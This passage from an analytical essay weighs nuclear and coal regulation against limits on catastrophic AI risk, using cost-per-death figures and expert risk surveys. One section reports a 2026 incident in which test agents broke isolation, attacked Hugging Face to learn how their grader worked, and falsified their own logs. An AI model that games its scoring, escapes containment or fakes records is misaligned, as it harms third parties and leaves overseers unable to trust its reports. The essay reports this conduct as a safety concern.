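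$9.6 billion ÷ 11,000 ≈ $0.9 million per death, and $9.6 billion ÷ 4,200 ≈ $2.3 million

Nearly all of those deaths were from fine particles, not the toxic metals that the rules were officially meant to control. In 1989 the EPA had weighed the whole cost of better filters against the deaths from coal's radioactivity alone, and arrived at $22 billion per death prevented. This time it counted the benefits of removing everything the equipment would capture, and the same kind of control looked well worth its cost.

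In 2024 the EPA also lowered its limit for PM2.5 in outdoor air from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. It estimated that this would prevent up to 4,500 deaths in 2032 at a cost of about $590 million, or around $130,000 per death prevented. The limit covers pollution from all sources, including vehicles and factories, so only part of the improvement would come from coal plants.

### The exemptions and repeals of 2025 and 2026

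In April 2025 President Trump exempted about 70 coal plants from the 2024 particle limit for two years. The Clean Air Act allows this only if the technology to comply is not available and the exemption serves national security. The EPA had found a year earlier that most coal plants already met the limit, which makes it hard to argue that the technology was unavailable. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2024 changes, which returned every plant to the 2012 limits.

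This repeal is less harmful than it sounds. The EPA's 2024 analysis put the cost of the tighter particle limit at about twice the benefits it could express in dollars. Filters had already removed most of the ash, and each further tonne was expensive to catch. The last tightening of the coal rules may have been excessive by the same test that makes some ALARA spending look excessive. The 2012 limits on sulphur dioxide and acid gases, which matter far more, are still in force.

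The EPA's attempt to undo the new PM2.5 limit is much harder to defend. In November 2025 it asked a federal court to strike down the limit, arguing that the previous administration had not reviewed the science thoroughly enough. But at $130,000 per death prevented, the limit would be worth its cost even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits by a factor of fifty.

In January 2026 the EPA also stopped assigning a dollar value to the deaths that its air rules prevent by reducing PM2.5, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The estimates are uncertain, but leaving them out of the total has the same effect as valuing those deaths at zero. The NRC kept its linear model and its dollar value per person-rem, although the evidence on radiation at a few millirem is much weaker than the evidence on particles in ordinary city air. The double standard has therefore become worse on this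 point, because federal analysts can put a dollar value on a cancer that a reactor might cause, but the EPA no longer puts one on a death from PM2.5.

### Is the gap closing?

The gap in deaths between coal and nuclear power has narrowed a great deal since the 1990s because coal plants became cleaner or closed; nuclear rules contributed little. The gap between the written standards is changing less because the government is now loosening both.

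The two changes have very unequal effects. On 23 May 2025, the day Trump signed the nuclear order, the Department of Energy ordered the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before its owner planned to close it. At the 2020 death rate, an average coal plant generating 7 terawatt-hours a year would kill about 15 people a year. That is about sixteen times the 0.9 deaths a year expected if every reactor in the country multiplied its routine releases by two and a half.

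A consistent policy that valued each death prevented at $9 million would let nuclear companies stop spending far more than $5,200 to avoid a person-rem. It would leave the accident rules alone unless someone showed that a particular requirement cost more than it was worth. It would keep the 2012 coal limits and the 2024 limit on PM2.5, and it might well drop the 2024 limit on ash. The government has proposed or made both of the changes that loosen a rule, but it is also trying to remove the PM2.5 limit, which is the best value of them all on the EPA's figures.

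## What does the comparison imply for limits on AI risk?

The history of nuclear power is a reason to avoid expensive AI rules that target small, routine harms, but it is a weak argument against limits on catastrophic AI risk, because AI lacks most of the features that caused strict nuclear rules to increase deaths. Published expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk are roughly 14 to 1,100 times the cancer risk that the NRC accepts near a reactor.

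The argument against strict AI limits goes roughly as follows:

1. The government regulated nuclear power more strictly than coal, although coal killed far more people for the same amount of electricity.
2. The strict rules stopped companies from building reactors, coal plants supplied the electricity instead, and the smoke killed people.
3. AI resembles nuclear power in the 1970s, because its benefits are large and its feared worst case has never happened.
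4. Strict limits on AI would therefore cost more lives than they saved.

The historical claims are mostly right, although the number of deaths that strict nuclear rules caused is a rough guess. The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI resembles nuclear power.

### Who has used the argument

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, blames the decline of nuclear power on the precautionary principle, under which nobody may use a new technology until its makers show that it is harmless. In 2023 he said at a University of Austin summer programme that the principle "did not work well for the technology it was invented for", according to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*. In a manifesto that October, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such deaths a form of murder, as Fortune (2023) reported.

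His account of the principle's origin is doubtful. Legal scholars usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s, when officials wanted to cut smoke from power plants and factories. The principle would have saved many lives if it had been applied to American coal boilers.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls nuclear power "the ultimate example" of a technology lost to precaution. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he compares nuclear regulation with proposals to limit the computing power used for AI. He would allow precaution where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". That test is too demanding, because strict rules to prevent a catastrophic accident can save many lives even when one isn't highly probable, as it never was even at a Chernobyl-type reactor.

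Others worry about regulators' incentives. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the "NRC is a great analogy" for the kind of AI regulator he wanted. Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* replies that the public blames the NRC for an accident at a plant it approved, but never for the consequences of not approving one. Huber had similarly argued that consumers never learn what they have lost.

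In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) say they think barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. That is possible worldwide but high for the United States alone. If 22 more American reactors had opened, they would have prevented about 3,400 deaths a year between 1999 and 2007. At that rate, the total would reach 100,000 in about 30 years, but the number of preventable deaths a year fell steeply after 2007. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) gives a range of thousands to tens of thousands of deaths a year for some of the countries that have forgone nuclear power. The American estimate is at the lower end of that range.

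### How critics have answered

Winter and Bullock accept much of the case against nuclear regulation but point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They argue that some regulation is unavoidable if AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission did. A power reactor can't explode like a bomb, but the same AI model might help one user design a drug and another design a weapon. Winter and Bullock still oppose strict rules now, and want governments to spend heavily on expertise and information so that they can regulate competently if they need to.

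Another reply is that society can survive overregulation. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that nuclear rules probably slowed American economic growth, but that the following 45 years were hardly catastrophic. This leaves out the people whom coal smoke killed. But the country could still correct its mistake by fitting scrubbers to its coal plants or building reactors later, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction.

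Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, drew a different lesson from nuclear history. Governments restricted civilian reactors while racing to build nuclear weapons, and he expects them to hold back useful AI while developing military AI. Several readers disagreed on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posted the article. One replied that slowing commercial research would slow military AI too, since armies depend on the same basic science. Another said that Tabarrok would need to show that AI laws were more likely to resemble bad regulation than successes such as the Clean Air Act. The second objection is strong, because rules under that act contributed to the steep fall in deaths from American coal smoke.

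Effective altruists have also argued about whether overregulation killed nuclear power. One complained that people use the claim as a slogan about AI, while those who have studied nuclear power see regulation as one of several causes. Another answered that regulation still played a huge part. They nearly agreed that changing the rules during construction can do great damage. But for AI to fail in the same way, regulators would have to keep stopping the training of new models halfway, until the industry lost so many skilled people that relaxing the rules couldn't revive it.

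That is hard to imagine at present. Reactors took years to build, so new rules could take effect when one was only half finished. Companies train a new AI model in months and can often adapt to a new rule in the next model.

### Does AI replace something deadlier?

Nuclear and coal plants both generate electricity, so a terawatt-hour from one can replace a terawatt-hour from the other. Researchers can therefore estimate how many deaths resulted from closing a reactor or not building one. AI has no single alternative of this kind, and most of the work it takes over, such as writing software, causes very few deaths.

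Driverless cars are the closest AI parallel to nuclear power. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, nearly all in crashes involving human drivers. A rule that kept driverless cars off the road even if they were safer than human drivers would repeat almost exactly the mistake of holding nuclear power to stricter standards than coal.

Medicine fits the comparison less closely. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) lists better diagnosis and faster drug discovery among the benefits AI is already bringing. About 62 million people die each year worldwide, so if AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 620,000 more deaths. But nobody has measured how many deaths AI prevents now. Koonin also distinguishes rules on using AI from rules on developing more powerful models. A limit on the most powerful new models would not necessarily stop a hospital from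 using an existing one to read X-rays, although it might delay later discoveries.

AI developers also use comparisons, often judging a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to some baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers choose different baselines, and some use human performance. If a developer's baseline includes rival models, the test becomes looser whenever a rival releases a more dangerous one. By contrast, the NRC aims for nuclear power to be no riskier than competing ways to make electricity, a goal that becomes stricter as those competitors become safer.

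### What is AI's safety record?

By the time of the main disputes over nuclear safety, researchers could measure radiation doses and count years of reactor operation. Reactors worldwide have now operated for more than 20,000 reactor-years, with a few severe accidents. AI has a growing list of incidents but no comparable record.

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could exploit known flaws in software. The test launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning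 and collaboration* (2026).

The trouble began when agents got tasks that turned out to be impossible, usually because nobody could exploit the flaw they had been given. They looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Some also learned to disguise their actions by making the log record a different command from the one they ran. METR found at least some falsification of this kind in about 7 percent of the logs it evaluated.

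The failure resembles the example of two emergency pumps that share a switch. All the agents installed software from the same internal store, where they could leave messages for each other. A calculation that treated each agent as isolated would have given a very low chance that hundreds would act together.

The investigation is less complete than a nuclear regulator's would be. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, by invitation. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long logs, and described the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR thought nothing important was missing except where noted. METR also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. By contrast, NRC inspectors work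 permanently at every operating American plant and don't need the owner's invitation.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The incidents show that agents sometimes get around their developers' controls, but nobody can calculate an accident rate from them because no one publishes an AI equivalent of reactor-years. The models also change every few months, so last year's rate might not apply to this year's models.

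Experience could never settle the question of extinction anyway. Suppose people wanted to be 95 percent confident, from survival alone, that the risk was below 2 in a million a year. They would have to survive for

ln(20) ÷ 0.000002 ≈ 1.5 million years

### How large is the worst case?

A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, which limits how much it can release. Chernobyl released a large part of its most dangerous material, and the middle projection of the resulting deaths is 16,000. The worst case some researchers fear from AI is the death of all 8.3 billion people, about half a million times as many.

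Experts disagree about whether that could happen. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, argued that there was no scientific basis for predicting how or when an AI with general human abilities would emerge, whereas scientists had studied nuclear catastrophe since the Manhattan Project. AI has become far more capable since 2023, but nobody has worked out a sequence of failures that would lead to extinction and measured the probability of each step. This makes the risk uncertain but doesn't show that it is low.

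Smaller AI disasters are easier to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave 70 percent, and the general public gave 35 percent. Fukushima did more than $90 billion of damage, so the median expert thinks it more likely than not that an AI-driven event will cost about as much as Fukushima or kill at least 50 people by 2050.

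The economist Martin Weitzman argued that even a small chance of ruining the planet could justify strong climate policy. An energy researcher writing in Resources thinks this argument applies even more to extreme AI risk, because the danger may be only years away. The argument is sound, but deciding how strict the rules should be also requires some idea of the probability, since a one in a billion chance would justify much less than a one in a hundred chance.

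The fear may also shrink as people learn more. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on AI regulation, that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to those who first tried to govern it as AI's does now. But physics limits how much a reactor can release, and AI has no known equivalent.

### Routine harms and early warnings

The least justified nuclear rules demanded tiny reductions in routine releases, which could never add up to a disaster. Many AI rules also deal with routine harms, such as biased hiring software or the use of copyrighted songs. Tabarrok noted that at the Senate hearing where Altman testified, one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for a country singer. These may be legitimate concerns, but a small chance of extinction doesn't justify being especially strict about them.

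Khlaaf, who specialises in the safety of nuclear and AI systems, would object to separating the two. Small failures can combine into a catastrophe, so regulators check every part of a nuclear plant, including the concrete. Khlaaf argued that AI companies that compare their products to nuclear hazards should accept the same rigour for the systems they already sell. She pointed out that Altman had called for licences for future AI while complaining that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate existing systems.

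She is right about some small failures and not others. Releasing a little xenon doesn't make a meltdown more likely, but a valve that sticks open does, even if nobody is hurt the first time. An AI agent that falsifies its own log is like the stuck valve. A chatbot that reproduces song lyrics is more like the xenon release, because a thousand such cases wouldn't make a catastrophe more likely. Strict rules make more sense for failures that could lead to something much worse, even if those failures have done little damage so far.

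### Applying the reactor objective to AI

The NRC's cancer objective allows a nuclear plant to raise the average nearby resident's risk of dying from cancer by about 2 in a million a year. Human extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals its yearly probability. The same objective would allow a 2 in a million chance of extinction a year, or about 0.015 percent over the 74 years to 2100.

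The best-known expert estimate is from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports, 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Spread evenly over 74 years, the median becomes

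0.05 ÷ 74 ≈ 680 in a million a year

The question set no deadline, but even a 5 percent risk would have to be spread over 25,000 years to meet the objective.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller catastrophe, in which AI caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. If AI progress was slow, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent. If it was rapid, the figure was 10 percent. Such an event would give each person at least a 10 percent chance of dying, so for rapid progress the yearly risk is at least

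0.10 × 0.10 ÷ 74 ≈ 135 in a million

The last column of the table shows how many lives AI would have to save each year to offset the expected deaths, which are the yearly risk multiplied by 8.3 billion people.

| Estimate | Yearly risk to each person (per million) | Multiple of reactor objective | Lives AI must save each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC cancer objective | 2 | 1 | 17,000 |
| Forecasting panel, slow progress | 27 | 14 | 220,000 |
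| Forecasting panel, rapid progress | 135 | 68 | 1.1 million |
| 2023 survey, median | 680 | 340 | 5.6 million |
| 2023 survey, mean | 2,200 | 1,100 | 18 million |

The survey rows overstate the risk of death because some respondents were probably thinking of disempowerment, which people might survive. The panel rows may understate it because a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity might kill far more. All of these figures are judgments rather than measurements, and they depend heavily on who is asked and how. For example, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5 percent before the discussion began.

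The comparison with the NRC also favors AI in two ways. The objective for early deaths in reactor accidents, which may be a closer match for a sudden catastrophe, is four times stricter. And the objectives apply to each plant separately, whereas the AI estimates cover all developers together. If five companies each met an objective of 2 in a million, the combined risk could be 10 in a million.

British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 100 in a million a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Both survey figures and the rapid-progress forecast are above the upper level, while the slow-progress forecast is between the upper and lower levels. Even in the slow case, AI would meet the American objective only if the experts were overestimating the risk by a factor of 14.

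### How many lives would AI have to save?

The last column of the table shows that benefits could outweigh even a large risk if only people alive today count. At the survey's median, AI would need to prevent 5.6 million deaths a year, about 9 percent of the total. That would be extraordinary, but advances in medicine might eventually achieve it.

Counting years of life rather than deaths makes the test harder to pass. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, while a typical patient saved by better medicine might gain 10. On those assumptions, AI would have to prevent about 22 million deaths a year, more than a third of the world total.

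Future generations change the answer much more. About 130 million people are born each year, so extinction would prevent some 130 billion births over the next thousand years if that rate continued. Adding them to the people alive now gives

138 billion × 0.00068 ≈ 94 million lives lost a year in expectation

That is more than the 62 million people who die each year from all causes, so even preventing every death wouldn't make up for the risk. The risk outweighs that benefit once one counts about 640 years of future births.

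Many philosophers reject this calculation because a person who never exists can't be a victim. Others would give future people less weight because their existence is uncertain. People debating reactors could largely avoid this dispute because the deaths they weighed were mostly of people already alive or soon to be born.

AI might also prevent extinction from other causes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. For this reason, Winter and Bullock say they are "not convinced" that its risks are "more infinite" than its benefits. This is a good objection to counting future generations when estimating AI's risks but not its benefits.

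But the experts on the forecasting panel don't seem to expect faster AI progress to prevent many other catastrophes. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, including 10 percent from AI. With slow progress, AI's 2 percent made up about 30 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 7 percent. Both scenarios leave about 5 percent for other causes. This is a rough inference, because medians don't subtract exactly.

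Most proposals would delay AI rather than ban it for ever, which makes the comparison easier. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

1 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 1 in 8,300

With a thousand years of future births included, the figure is about 1 in 138,000. Slowing AI could prevent more deaths than it causes, even if Andreessen is right that it would cause deaths.

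The main uncertainty is whether delay would reduce the risk. A limit on American AI companies might not protect people if developers elsewhere carried on, whereas a safety rule for an American reactor protects its neighbours whatever other countries do. Koonin argues that inspectors could not verify an international limit, because training an AI model looks from outside like any other computing. This is probably too strong for the largest models, which need data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. But inspectors can't tell what a data centre's computers are doing just by seeing the building, and Koonin is right that a limit on AI would be much harder to verify than one on enriched uranium.

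### Which regime do AI laws resemble?

American AI developers face no equivalent of reactor licensing. The main state laws, including those in California and New York, require the largest companies to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois has also added audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

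| Rule | In force from | Main duties | Permission needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
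| Reactor licence | 1950s | Show that the design is safe; accept inspection; report a declared emergency within an hour | Yes |

These laws are closer to the federal Toxics Release Inventory than to either of Huber's categories. Since the late 1980s, the inventory has required factories to publish their emissions of listed chemicals but has not limited them. The AI laws don't screen new models, because a company can release one without permission, and they don't set a standard for how dangerous a model may be. Even the 1971 coal rules were stricter in one respect, since they limited how much dust a new boiler could emit.

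The penalties are small too. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Such lawsuits come after the damage, so they are a poor defence against a catastrophe that would leave no one to bring a suit.

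The federal government has ruled out licensing for now. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with government evaluators, and Koonin notes that the order forbids reading it as authorising mandatory licences. The same month, the government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. This was much more drastic than anything the state laws provide for, and the government did it without a published standard for acceptable risk.

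So the nuclear comparison can't show that present AI rules are too strict, but it is useful as a warning about how rules might develop. The NRC did much of its damage by changing requirements while plants were under construction, especially after Three Mile Island. Winter and Bullock fear a similar reaction if an unprepared government suddenly decides that AI is dangerous. Building expertise early would help, and so would deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable.

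### Setting a number for catastrophic AI risk

Nuclear regulators began this work long before they had reliable data. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, with the first formal methods for weighing the risks of nuclear technology. The NRC did not publish its safety goals until 1986, after the worst accident at a reactor it regulated and with most of its reactors already built or under construction. In American aviation, the rule of thumb is that failures that would bring down an airliner should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI system that ran continuously and failed catastrophically at that rate would have about a 9 in a million chance of such a failure each year.

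AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, promising extra precautions once a model can, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon. This is like regulating reactors by their size in megawatts, which would specify when owners must take more care but not how unlikely a disaster must be. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), assessors scored one developer 7 percent on setting a risk tolerance, because its framework described dangerous capabilities but never stated the most risk the company would accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that without a risk tolerance that society has agreed on, companies can call their systems safe by standards they choose themselves.

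One objection is that nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to check it against a limit. The Lewis committee's criticism of Rasmussen's study applies much more strongly to AI, and a wrong estimate could make people feel safer than they are. The NRC deals with part of this problem by setting simpler targets for events that come before mass deaths, such as damage to a reactor's core. An AI regulator could set similar targets for serious escapes from a developer's control.

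Suppose, as a made-up example, that every route to extinction begins with an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack, and that one happens each year. To meet the reactor objective, the safeguards that keep such an incident from ending in extinction could fail no more than 2 times in a million. If better security cut the incidents to one every hundred years, those safeguards could fail up to 2 times in 10,000. Nobody knows how often they would fail, but regulators could measure whether the incidents were becoming rarer.

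Such a goal would not affect many AI rules. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that nuclear comparisons distract from practical rules for each sector. That is probably right for hiring software or medical devices, and each sector's regulator can weigh costs against benefits as usual.

A numerical goal could also protect AI companies from excessive regulation, as the core-damage target can protect reactor owners. A developer that showed it was well within an agreed limit could resist demands for ever smaller reductions in risk, although on present evidence no developer could show that.
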